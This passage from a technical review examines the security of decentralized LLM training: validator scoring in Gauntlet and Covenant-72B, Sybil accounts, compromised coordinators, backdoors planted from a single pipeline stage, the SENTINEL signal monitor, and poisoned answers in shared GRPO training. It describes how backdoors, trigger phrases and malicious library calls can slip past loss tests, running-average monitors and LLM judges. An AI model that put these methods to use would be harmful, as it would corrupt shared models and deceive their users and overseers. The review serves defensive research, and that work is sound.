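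This scaling handles differences in the size of updates, which the loss test cannot detect. According to the pseudocode for the smaller run, the validator tested only the sign of each entry in an update, so multiplying an update by 100 would not have changed its loss score.

### One live run and two simulated problems

Lidin and colleagues ran Gauntlet for 20,000 rounds with real participants, who earned tokens for their work. The resulting model scored about the same as one they trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and the Gauntlet model scored 71.4% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, against 71.9% for the conventional one. In the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in the conventional run. They suggest that contributors were processing extra data to earn more, which is plausible, though nobody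 could measure how much data each one used. They estimate that the whole run used 100 to 200 billion tokens of data.

The validators could run the loss test on only five contributors per round. Most of the 15 updates in each average therefore seem to have entered the model because of their senders' earlier ratings. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could do damage with a single bad update before its rating fell.

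A controlled simulation of Gauntlet compared three contributors. One processed the standard 400,000 tokens per round, another processed 800,000, and the third paused for three rounds and then continued from its outdated model. The ratings quickly placed the contributor with more data first and penalized the one with the outdated model. This is good evidence that Gauntlet can detect differences in how much work contributors do and identify one that has fallen behind.

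The simulations did not include anyone who copied an update, registered twice or tried to sabotage the model. Lidin and colleagues say that dividing updates by their norms greatly reduced the effect of faulty or hostile contributors in practice, but they give no figures. For Covenant-72B, they report that the validator rejected some submissions for poor quality or suspected copying. On average it used 16.9 of 24.4 submissions although it had room for 20, so it seems to have left places empty rather than fill them with suspect submissions. They do not break down the rejections by cause, so readers cannot tell how many of the rejected submissions came from attackers.

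Neither the Gauntlet paper nor the main text of the Covenant-72B report describes a test with a backdoor. One remaining risk the paper lists is malicious behavior that the scoring fails to detect.

### Why a backdoor could pass

An attacker could train on all of its assigned text and mix in some poisoned documents. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, and most of all on the assigned text, so it would score well on both parts of the main test. The poison would take up some training time, but an attacker with extra hardware could make up for that. In the simulation, the contributor who processed twice the data easily outranked the standard one.

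The validator would notice the backdoor only if the trigger happened to appear in its test text. If the trigger again appears in one passage in a million, and each test uses 100 passages, the chance that a test includes it is one in 10,000. If the validator tested the attacker every fifth round for all 6,100 rounds of Covenant-72B's main phase, the chance that at least one test included the trigger would be about 11%. One terrible result among more than 1,200 would hardly affect the attacker's rating, because OpenSkill is designed to smooth out such results.

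A backdoor that has already entered the shared model is even harder to notice. The loss score is the difference between the losses before and after an update, and both would include the backdoor's effect, so it would mostly cancel out. An honest contributor whose update happened to weaken the backdoor would get almost no credit for it.

All of this is inferred from how the score works, and neither report describes an attack that tested it. The demonstrated attacks were on other systems. Tang and colleagues got a triggered backdoor past a check of ordinary performance, but with different scoring and far fewer participants. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) comes from a middle pipeline stage, whereas Gauntlet was built for contributors who hold full copies of the model. Gauntlet's noise, compression and competition might make a backdoor harder to insert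 than the argument suggests. Running a small copy of the system with one attacker could test this.

A validator could also test for backdoors. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), contributors check how one another's models react to an example placed in the prompt, then reject a sender by majority vote. In one test run, honest senders never averaged above 10.1% on this check, while the attacker averaged 93.3% in round 3. By round 24 the attacker's average had fallen to 46.7%, and some receivers had begun to score it below the threshold for rejection. The proposed explanation is that the model had memorized the backdoor so well that an example in the prompt no longer changed its behavior much. A long run would allow much more time for this memorization, so a check like this would be most useful early on.

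### What another account costs

Gauntlet gives every selected account the same weight in the average, so a Sybil attacker gains influence with each account that is selected. The payment formula is meant to discourage this by squaring the difference between each score and the lowest one, so that one strong account earns more than several weak ones.

Suppose someone could run either one account that scores 1.0 above the minimum or two that each score 0.6 above it. In relative terms, the single account earns 1.0 and the pair earns 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. But if both accounts in the pair make the top 15, they supply two-fifteenths of the average instead of one-fifteenth. An attacker who wants influence therefore does better with two accounts, even though a contributor who wants money does better with one.

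The test on assigned text makes splitting require more computing, because each account receives its own text. If two accounts upload identical work for one assignment, one of their $\mu$ values should fall towards zero. But the test records only which score is higher, not by how much, so an attacker might train once on half of each account's text and submit slightly different versions of the result from both. Each version would tend to do better on its own assigned text than on other text, and the attacker would need only about as much computing as one honest contributor. Nothing published indicates whether this would work.

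The price of hardware is the main barrier to an attacker in Covenant-72B. But Gauntlet pays for useful updates, and a careful poisoner would send them, so the payments would cover part of the cost of the attack. Requiring a deposit from each contributor would raise the upfront cost, but the project could confiscate the deposit only after catching the attacker. Deposits would therefore deter sabotage more than backdoors, which are harder to detect.

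Smaller models need cheaper hardware and so lose most of this protection. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) compares several ways to protect votes on whether to accept a new model when anyone can create accounts. With one vote per account, the system fails once fake accounts outnumber honest ones. One alternative requires five seconds of computation for each new account, but a single processor could still create 1,000 accounts in under an hour and a half. Weighting votes by reputation did better in the simulation, but new accounts started with a reputation of 0.5. If votes were proportional to reputation and honest members had reached 1.0, an attacker could outvote them with just over two new accounts per honest member.

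Reputation protects a run better when it takes work to earn. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) requires newcomers to earn trust by computing gradients that are not added to the model. An attacker must do this work for every account, so its influence depends on how much computing power it can sustain. This works better against an attacker with little hardware than against a patient one who has enough to complete the trial and behaves well throughout.

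The older solution was to control who could join. In the volunteer run described in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021), moderators kept a list of approved people. An outside identity service confirmed each person's identity, and the run's server then issued a temporary access pass. This makes mass registration much harder, but the run is no longer permissionless.

### Who checks the validator?

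On Bittensor, several validators submit scores, and the network combines them to decide what each contributor earns. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, though, the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of updates to average. If that validator were dishonest, it could put its own accounts on the list without needing them to score well. Honest contributors had good reason to follow the list even if they doubted it, because anyone who averaged different updates would drift from the shared model and fail the next synchronization check.

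Other participants can check some of this during the run. The updates are public, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the loss test on other text and see whether the chosen contributors still score well. Loss scores are noisy, so one odd choice would prove little, but a consistent preference for poor performers would be hard to explain. This check would not catch a validator that favored accounts whose updates scored well but contained a hidden backdoor.

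Gorbunov and colleagues propose a stricter scheme that does not rely on one trusted party. Randomly chosen participants check others' gradients, and if one of them accuses someone, everyone repeats the disputed calculation. False accusers are removed from the run. This requires a calculation with one right answer, which Gauntlet no longer has because contributors can choose their own methods.

Stake is a weak safeguard if a few people hold most of it. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of the network, finds that in more than half of its subnets (separate projects with their own participants), under 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. One person can own several wallets, so control may be even more concentrated. The figures cover the whole network in mid-2025 and do not show who controlled scoring during the Covenant-72B run.

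A dispute over Bittensor, the network beneath the run, gives auditors a good reason to ask who could change the network's rules, as well as who ran the validator. When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also accused him of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves denied having the power to do that, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports, but did not respond to the claim about upgrades. Both men co-authored the Gauntlet paper. Their dispute was over money and control, and in these reports neither accuses the other of tampering with the model.

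### A server that poisons the model itself

A coordinator can tamper with the model directly, as well as choose bad updates. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated a federated project whose central server adds a backdoor to the model after training ends. The project fine-tunes a model to answer medical, mental health or legal questions. When a question ends with a certain phrase, the poisoned model gives a relevant answer that also advertises a business.

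The server has no access to the participants' private data, which is an obstacle. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on one medical dataset with four participants. Another language model scored the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Text the server used for poisoning | Attack success | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 7.69 |
| Questions and answers invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
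| A public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The participants' private data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Text reconstructed from the participants' updates | 95% | 7.41 |

The last row is the attack that Zhu and colleagues propose. The server uses a fraction of the updates to work out which words probably appeared in the participants' text, and an outside language model turns those words into realistic questions and answers, some with the advertisement. In most tests the server used 20% of the updates, but 5% gave success rates of 90% to 100% on the two datasets they tried. The extra work took about an hour and a half, compared with nine minutes for ordinary averaging.

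The attack's success rate was 95% to 100% for fully fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on four datasets, but fell to 75% in some tests of Qwen3-8B. Each test set had only 100 questions, and in some of the experiments the same language model wrote the poisoned text and judged the answers, so small differences in quality mean little. Zhu and colleagues used public datasets and attacked no real service. They note that a malicious server may have simpler options, such as editing the model directly or changing the instructions the model receives in use.

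The attack still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time under secure aggregation. The sum of the updates revealed enough about the participants' data for the attack to work, and the protocol did not prevent the server from changing the model after computing that sum. Adding random noise to the updates cut the quality of a clean model's answers from 7.69 to 3.69, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

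Participants had more success with checks of their own. The poisoning changed the model 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as a normal round did, so anyone who had kept earlier versions could have noticed the jump. But a careful server could limit the size of its change. Further fine-tuning on clean data also weakened the backdoor, cutting its success rate from 95% to 80% after 20 steps, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted before fine-tuning was far more durable, so this remedy isn't reliable in general.

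Covenant-72B's coordinator would have found it harder to slip in a change during the open run, because contributors computed the average themselves. During the offline fine-tuning, the coordinator was in much the same position as the server in this experiment, except that it chose the training data and so would not have had to reconstruct text. Comparing the size of the change would not reveal tampering, because legitimate fine-tuning on that scale also changes a model a great deal. Users who distrust that stage can take the last checkpoint Lidin and colleagues released from before it and, with enough hardware, fine-tune it on text they choose.

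## Poisoning from inside a split model

The Covenant-72B validator could test a contributor by applying its update to the full model and measuring the loss. This test is harder when each contributor holds only a few layers, as in Pluralis-8B, because a few layers cannot predict text by themselves.

A contributor running a middle stage receives activations from the previous stage and, during the backward pass, gradients that measure how the loss would change if its output changed slightly. A dishonest contributor can falsify the activations it sends forward, the gradients it sends back, or its own weights.

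A middle stage receives activations rather than the training text or the model's answers. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) describes how a malicious stage can use these activations to recover private training data without disturbing the run.

### Why comparing updates fails

Rules such as Krum and the median compare several updates to the same weights. If only one machine holds each stage, these rules have nothing to compare, because the other stages' updates are for different layers. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) call this a "lack of comparable values" in *Position*.

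A false signal also corrupts the work of honest contributors. Suppose a toy model has three stages, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. The weights are 2, 3 and 0.5, the input is 1, the correct answer is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. In the right-hand column, stage 2 reverses the sign of the number it sends forward but does everything else correctly.

| | Stage 2 is honest | Stage 2 reverses the sign |
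|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 sends | 2 | 2 |
| Stage 2 sends | 6 | −6 |
| Stage 3 predicts | 3 | −3 |
| Gradient for stage 3's weight | −6 | 42 |
| Gradient for stage 1's weight | −1.5 | −10.5 |

The false signal makes Stage 3 lower its weight instead of raising it. Stage 1 moves its weight in the right direction but seven times too far. A coordinator looking for strange updates would find these two, both from honest contributors, while the attacker could submit any update it liked for its own weight.

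When several machines hold the same stage, as in Pluralis-8B, the coordinator can compare their updates. But a machine can submit a normal update to its own layers and still send false activations to the next stage. The activations are hard to compare directly because each machine processes different text.

### Sabotage and duplicated work

Lu and colleagues simulated two crude attacks on language models during fine-tuning, with each model divided among six machines. One attack reversed the sign of the activations, and the other replaced the returning gradients with random noise. They assumed that the first and last stages, which handle the text and the loss, were trustworthy. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), defines the *attack rate* as the chance that the attacker manipulated a stage in a given training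 step.

At an attack rate of 70%, perplexity rose more than tenfold in 10 of 12 tests. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, reversing the signs raised it from 53 to 3,226 on one collection of web text, an increase that anyone monitoring the run would notice. At 30%, the results were mixed, and the attacked model had lower perplexity than the clean one in seven of the 12 tests. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had trained for too long and overfitted, meaning that they had learned their training text too closely. Overfitting would make the clean models a poor baseline, but that hardly matters when perplexity rises into the thousands.

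In the proposed defense, each machine also keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers. Stage 3, for example, receives stage 2's input and output, repeats the calculation and raises an alarm if the results differ. Stage 2 could send a false input with the correct output for it, so stage 3 also gets stage 1's output directly.

An alarm does not identify the attacker, because stage 3 could have raised it falsely. Lu and colleagues therefore route all signals through a trusted server, which narrows the suspects to stages 2 and 3. The server skips both stages for that batch and connects stage 1 to stage 4, so training can continue. Models trained this way under attack had lower perplexity than clean models in all eight reported tests. Skipping layers may have reduced overfitting, so the results show that training recovered but not that the defense improves a well-trained model.

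The paper's claimed 100% detection rate comes from a logical argument, not a measurement. The argument assumes that only one stage is malicious at a time. If the same attacker controlled stages 2 and 3, stage 3 could let stage 2's false output pass and process it correctly, and stage 4 would find nothing wrong. The check also roughly doubles the computation, a general problem with recomputation methods.

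### A backdoor in one stage

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., March 2026) describes a much less visible attack, in which the attacker changes its own weights and then computes its signals from them as usual.

Before the shared training starts, the attacker takes the public base model and trains only the layers it expects to hold. Its training examples pair harmful requests with harmful answers when the trigger is present and with proper responses when it is absent. It then subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get the change that installs the backdoor. During the shared training, the attacker does its assigned work but occasionally adds a small part of this change to its layers. It doesn't need to see the text the others are training on.

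Ersoy and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, divided into four equal stages. The simulated attacker controlled only the second stage while the full model trained on conversations about finance. The validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, stayed close to that of a clean run. Another language model judged whether the trained model's answers to harmful requests were safe.

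| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 20% |
| Fine-tuning under attack, trigger present | 94% |
| The same, after further safety training | More than 60% |

Ordinary fine-tuning can itself weaken a model's refusals, as the clean model's 20% shows. The attack therefore accounts for about 74 percentage points of the 94%.

The further safety training used the same collection of harmful requests as the attacker, but paired them with proper responses. It erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start, but not when the change was added gradually. The training was fairly mild, with 500 steps at a tenth of the learning rate used for the finance data, so stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor.

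The attacker must know the base model and which layers it will hold. Ersoy and colleagues argue that open fine-tuning projects have to reveal the base model anyway, and that an attacker who doesn't know which stage it will hold could prepare a separate change for each one. Both points are convincing for fine-tuning. But a run that starts from scratch, like Pluralis-8B, has no finished base model on which an attacker could prepare a change, and each contributor receives only its own stage.

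Pluralis-8B also had several machines per stage. If eight machines fully averaged their weights, an attacker's change would shrink to an eighth. The attacker could compensate by making the change eight times larger, but norm clipping or a median might then catch or limit it. Ersoy and colleagues tested neither and leave defenses to future work.

The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and one position in the pipeline. According to the paper's summary, the attack works regardless of the subject or dataset. This is plausible because the attacker prepares the change without the shared training data, but the experiments covered only finance.

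Lu and colleagues' duplicated layers might catch this attack, depending on how the neighbor updates its copy. If the neighbor calculates every update itself, its results will stop matching the attacker's once the attacker alters its stage. If it downloads the attacker's current weights, it will copy the backdoor and find no difference.

### SENTINEL: checking signals against a running average

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a way to catch false signals without repeating any work. They work at Pluralis Research. In their design, trusted verifiers sit between the stages and keep a running average of the signals that pass through:

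$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average of the activations that the machines in one stage send at step $t$, and $\beta$ is usually 0.9. With that value, if the running average for one entry is 2.0 and the new activations average 2.4, the running average becomes 2.04. The verifier keeps a similar running average for gradients.

It then compares each machine's signal with the running average on four measures: the average absolute difference, a squared difference after standardizing both signals, the share of entries with opposite signs, and how differently the values are distributed. A machine that fails any of these tests gets a violation.

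The limits adapt as training progresses. The verifier finds the median and quartiles of the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps. Suppose the median is 1.0 and the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.2, a gap of 0.3. With a multiplier of 1.5, the verifier accepts distances within 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 of the median, from 0.55 to 1.45. It adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms rare.

Five violations lead to a ban, and 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban. When a verifier flags a signal, it warns the other verifiers so that they don't blame honest machines for the consequences. It also replaces the affected gradients with their running average.

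The main experiments simulated 128 machines, eight in each of 16 stages, training a model of 0.6 billion weights. In the tests below, a quarter of the machines in each attacked stage were malicious, though they did not all attack at the same time.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 11.761 |
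| Activations with all signs reversed | 100% | 3.824 | 4.109 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.830 | 3.892 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.826 | 10.157 |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.893 | 3.893 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.990 | 3.982 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined training, but it missed every attacker in four of the gradient tests on this dataset, two of which appear in the table. The final loss was 0.07 to 0.17 higher than in a clean run, which is more than the gap between SparseLoCo and DiLoCo, although Dolatabadi and colleagues call the effect of such missed attacks negligible.

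When 37.5% of the machines were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, SENTINEL detected 87% to 92% of the attackers on three datasets. Between 8% and 18% of the machines it flagged were honest. On a model of 4 billion weights with 176 machines, it detected 69% of attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack. It also kept attacks from disrupting training in a test on 128 rented cloud machines, though the attackers were again simulated.

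### What SENTINEL assumes and costs

The design requires honest verifiers, honest machines at both ends of the model, and an initial period without attackers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main experiments. These conditions are realistic for a company like Pluralis Research, which ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B itself.

The design also requires that most machines in every stage be honest. The experiments guaranteed this by fixing the number of attackers per stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest assigning machines to stages at random, but this works poorly when stages are small. If each machine has a 25% chance of being malicious and 13 untrusted stages have eight machines each, attackers have about a 79% chance of making up at least half of some stage. With 100 machines per stage, the chance would be negligible.

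The verifiers are cheap to run. In Pluralis-8B and similar systems, trainers already carry the signals between stages and could check them on ordinary processors. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.154 an hour per trainer and $1.212 per worker. At those prices, the 32 trainers in their cloud test would cost about 3% as much as its 128 workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues also list a speed of 12,966 tokens per second with verifiers, compared with 6,483 for full duplication. That comparison is conceptual, and the exact factor of two suggests that it assumes checking takes no time.

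### The convergence guarantee

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a proof that attackers who avoid detection can do only limited damage to training. After $T$ steps, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert^2 \leq \frac{L_0-L^*}{aT}+\frac{C\zeta^2+D\sigma^2}{a}$$

The left side is the average squared size of the gradient, which gets smaller as training settles. $L_0$ is the starting loss, $L^*$ is a lower bound on the loss, and $a$, $C$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the optimizer and the model. The first term on the right shrinks as training continues. The rest comes from $\sigma^2$, the normal randomness of training batches, and $\zeta$, supposedly the largest error that undetected attackers can add to the gradient. The proof makes $\zeta$ proportional to the detection limit, so a stricter limit gives a stronger guarantee.

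The proof seems to have a gap. It shows that a small enough change will escape detection, then treats every undetected change as if it were that small. Suppose the running average is 10 and an honest machine would send 12. An attacker who sends 8 is just as far from the average but has changed the signal by 4. A corrected bound would have to allow for the normal spread of honest signals, so it would be weaker.

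### Why convergence does not rule out a backdoor

Even a flawless version of this proof would not rule out a backdoor. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL against attackers who falsified signals, but not against a backdoor placed directly in a stage's weights. In one test, the attackers knew how the running average worked, and in another, Krum combined the updates within each stage. The paper lists backdoors among the remaining threats and says its main concern is disruption.

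Like the proofs for robust averaging, the guarantee covers only the average loss on the training text. If the trigger never appears in that text, the bound can hold no matter how the model responds to the trigger. For example, Ersoy and colleagues' backdoored model learned its finance task almost as well as the clean model.

SENTINEL might catch that attack if the altered weights noticeably changed the activations on ordinary text. But the attacker trained those weights to behave normally without the trigger and added the change gradually, so the running average could adapt to it. In Ersoy and colleagues' setup, the attacker was the only machine in its stage, so the average would have consisted entirely of its own signals.

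In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) defend against backdoors by assigning training steps to outside providers at random and checking a sample of the work. Honest updates gradually overwrite a backdoor, while the attacker risks being caught. They report strong suppression of backdoors when checking only 10% of steps, and prove that under their assumptions the attacker's chance of success falls to zero in the long run.

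That approach would have to change to stop an attacker who keeps sole control of one stage, because no honest contributor ever trains that stage's layers. Rotating machines between stages might help, but Hu and colleagues found that honest training does not always overwrite a backdoor.

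## Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

Machines in a split model exchange activations and gradients, which are meaningless to a human reader. In shared reinforcement learning, the contributors exchange ordinary text. Copies of the model write answers to questions in mathematics, programming and similar subjects, and a program scores each answer, for example by comparing its final number with an answer key. Poisoning looks easier to detect here, since anyone can read a suspicious answer and the attacker doesn't control the scoring program.

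*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the most common algorithm for this kind of training as essentially robust to one older attack, in which someone corrupts the human ratings that teach a model which answers people prefer. A fixed scoring rule replaces those ratings, so the attacker has none to corrupt. But the paper assumes that a trusted party runs the machines that write the answers, which isn't guaranteed in a permissionless run.

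### How group-relative policy optimization works

The algorithm is *group-relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the scoring program gives each one a reward $r_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ to get the answer's *advantage*:

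$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four contributors, A, B, C and D, each answer the same question, and an answer gets a reward of 1 if its final number is correct and 0 otherwise. D is an attacker who has added an irrelevant phrase to the working.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus the mean (0.25) | Advantage |
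|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| B: wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C: wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D: right, with the phrase | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |

The standard deviation here is 0.433. If B and C had also been right, D's advantage would have been only 0.58. If all four had been right, the rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the group. An attacker therefore has the most influence on questions that the honest contributors usually get wrong.

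### One score for every word

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens. In the simplest version, the update moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid q,\, a_{i,<t})$$

where $|a_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading the question $q$ and the tokens before it. If D's answer has 100 tokens, each one gets the same factor of 1.73/100, whether it belongs to the calculation or to the inserted phrase.

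The model may even learn the phrase faster than the calculation. The gradient with respect to a chosen token's raw output score is $1 - \pi_\theta$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gave that token. This gradient is 0.05 for a token with 95% probability and 0.999, about 20 times as large, for a token with 0.1% probability.

A model training alone would almost never write the phrase, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Sharing answers removes this protection, because each participant learns from other people's text as if its own model had written it. But sharing can also improve training. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) used a method from the company Gensyn to train eight models of 0.5 billion weights each, letting every model learn from a mixture of its own answers and the others'. An even mixture gave 94% more total reward than training alone.

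The models also almost immediately picked up the answer format that the scoring program expected, without being rewarded for it specifically. An unwanted habit could presumably spread in the same way. Amico and colleagues later ran an open demonstration with thousands of volunteers' machines, which sampled one another's answers at random without filtering. They did not test an attacker, but they suggest filtering as future work for large groups whose members cannot trust one another.

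### Four attacks on small models

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested such an attack in *Hail to the Thief*. Two of the three work at Gensyn. Most of their simulations used four copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, three honest and one malicious. In each round, the group trained on 32 questions with 12 answers each. The attacker knew the correct answers, which is realistic when the questions come from a public dataset or a stronger model can solve them.

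In the first attack, the malicious participant solved school mathematics problems correctly but added an irrelevant phrase to the working. The attack counted as a success when an honest model wrote the phrase in its answer to a new question. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post about the research, reports that the phrase had spread almost completely within 20 rounds. The highest success rate in the paper was 100%, reached within 50 rounds. In another test, the honest models learned to insert a nonsense phrase into every sentence, so the attack doesn't need natural wording.

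The second attack taught the models that 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 equal 5. The attacker chose problems whose solutions involve one of these calculations and rewrote the working to use the false result, but still gave the correct final answer to earn the reward. After 20 rounds, the honest models answered 5 more than half the time when they did either calculation. Their accuracy fell sharply on problems that needed one of these calculations but hardly changed on others. Of the four attacks, this one is the closest to a backdoor, although its trigger is common and easy to test.

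In the third attack, the models solved mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. The attacker's programs called an unnecessary outside library, which its owner could later change to do something harmful. Blagoev and colleagues counted the attack as successful only when an honest model's program ran a function from the library. They counted it as a failure when a program imported the library without using it or called a function it didn't contain. But importing a hostile library can be dangerous in itself, because it can run the library's code.

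In the fourth attack, the malicious participant gave correct but needlessly long answers, and the honest models learned to write longer ones too. This wastes computing power, and writing answers already uses more of it than any other part of the process. The models could use at most 1,024 tokens for a question and its answer. Raising the limit to 1,280 or 1,536 did not lengthen the answers much further.

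The attacks were more of a nuisance than a hidden danger, since none used a secret trigger and anyone who read a few answers from the finished model would notice the phrase. But they show that a participant can use text alone to teach other models something the scoring program never checks.

### The same questions or their own

The four contributors can divide the work in two ways. In the *horizontal* arrangement, they all answer the same questions, and each writes 3 of the 12 answers to every question. In the *vertical* arrangement, each contributor picks its own questions and writes all 12 answers to them. The attacker supplies 96 of the 384 answers in a round under either arrangement, but has different opportunities in each.

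An attacker who picks the questions can choose ones that suit the attack. The false arithmetic attack depended on this, because few problems in the dataset involve 2 + 2. The attacker also writes the other answers in the group, so it can include bad ones to make its poisoned answers look better. When everyone answers the same questions, the attacker can put poisoned answers into every group, which suited the library attack, but those answers have to compete with honest ones.

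The advantage formula gives a rough idea of how much this competition matters. The table shows the sum of the poisoned answers' advantages divided by the total number of answers in the round, assuming every poisoned answer is correct. For the vertical arrangement, the calculation also assumes that half of the attacker's answers are deliberately wrong, which gives the other, poisoned half the greatest total effect.

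| Honest answers that are correct | Attacker's push, same questions | Attacker's push, own questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.13 |

On this estimate, shared questions give an attacker more influence early in training but less once the honest models are good at the task. Its influence through its own questions doesn't fade. Blagoev and colleagues likewise calculate that poisoned answers lose influence in the horizontal arrangement as honest ones improve, but are still effective when honest answers earn an average reward of 0.4. A coordinator who assigns the questions therefore removes the attacker's most lasting advantage, but should watch the first rounds especially closely.

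### Could the model have written this?

If all participants hold the same model, each can check whether that model could plausibly have generated an answer it receives. The receiver runs the text through its own copy once and checks the probability it assigns to each token. This is much faster than generating an answer, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

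The check relies on the rule the participants use to pick tokens. If they agree to choose only from the ten most likely candidates at each step, a token ranked 5,000th cannot be genuine. An irrelevant phrase usually contains several such tokens. The check caught every answer with the inserted phrase and also stopped the library calls.

The check caught only 21.5% of the answers with false arithmetic. After "2 + 2 =", a small model may well have 5 among its ten most likely tokens, so the wrong answer is unlikely but possible. The check will probably also weaken as an attack succeeds, because each false sum that gets through makes the next one more probable under the shared model. Long answers also pass because each token is plausible on its own.

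Blagoev and colleagues proposed but did not implement a stricter version that uses reproducible generation, in which a public random seed lets another participant regenerate the answer exactly. This would also stop an attacker who generates many answers with the correct model and submits only those that lean in a preferred direction. A probability check would pass all of those answers.

### A second model as judge

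The probability check doesn't work when participants train different models, as they did in Gensyn's demonstration, because a token that one model would never write may be normal for another. For this case, Blagoev and colleagues used a separate language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, as a judge. It writes a short criticism of each answer and judges whether the answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious material. If the answer fails either test, its reward becomes zero.

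| Type of answer | Probability check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Caught 100% | Caught 91.7% |
| False arithmetic | Caught 21.5% | Caught 95.2% |
| Calls to an outside library | Stopped | Did not work on code |
| Needlessly long | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The judge did much better than the probability check at catching false arithmetic because it can detect a mistake even when a small model might plausibly have made it. Gensyn reports that the judge did not work on programming tasks, which were too hard for it to assess. Participants who train different models therefore have no demonstrated defense against the library attack, arguably the most dangerous of the four.

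The judge greatly reduces the share of rewarded answers poisoned by the inserted-phrase attack. Suppose all 96 of the attacker's answers in a round earn the reward, and honest participants get 40% of their 288 answers right. Without the judge, 45% of the rewarded answers are poisoned. If the judge catches 91.7% of the poisoned answers and accepts every correct honest answer, that share falls to about 6%.

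A judge can also reject good answers. In GRPO, this does more harm than discarding them, because a rejected answer gets a reward of zero. If another answer in the group earns a reward, the rejected one gets a negative advantage and the model learns to avoid it. Blagoev and colleagues found that the judge slowed learning. When the judge catches a poisoned answer, the update discourages the correct steps in it along with the unwanted text.

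A better judge would make fewer mistakes, but this one was already more than five times the size of the models being trained. A small project can use a stronger public model to judge school mathematics, but a project trying to train the best open model in some field may not have a stronger one available.

### Defenses that failed

Several defenses that need fewer resources did not work. The first added a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior, a standard option in GRPO that many projects leave out. At two strengths, the penalty barely slowed the inserted-phrase attack and made honest training worse.

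Blagoev and colleagues rejected the idea of removing answers with unusual rewards, a method similar to the robust averages that federated projects use. Early in training, an honest model gets few answers right and learns mainly from those, so the filter would discard the correct answers it learns from.

Letting each model judge incoming answers itself would have removed the need for a separate judge, but at first the models could hardly produce a clear yes or no. Later they accepted every answer, because GRPO rewarded them for correct answers and never for rejecting a poisoned one. Asking the models to rewrite the answers was also unreliable, since they sometimes copied the poison instead of removing it.

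Scoring each step or token separately would address the underlying weakness, and Gensyn lists this as future work. The scorer could reward D's calculation and penalize the phrase. But it would have to be good enough at the task to judge every step, and a project with such a scorer might have less need for outside contributors' answers.

### Attackers who know the defense

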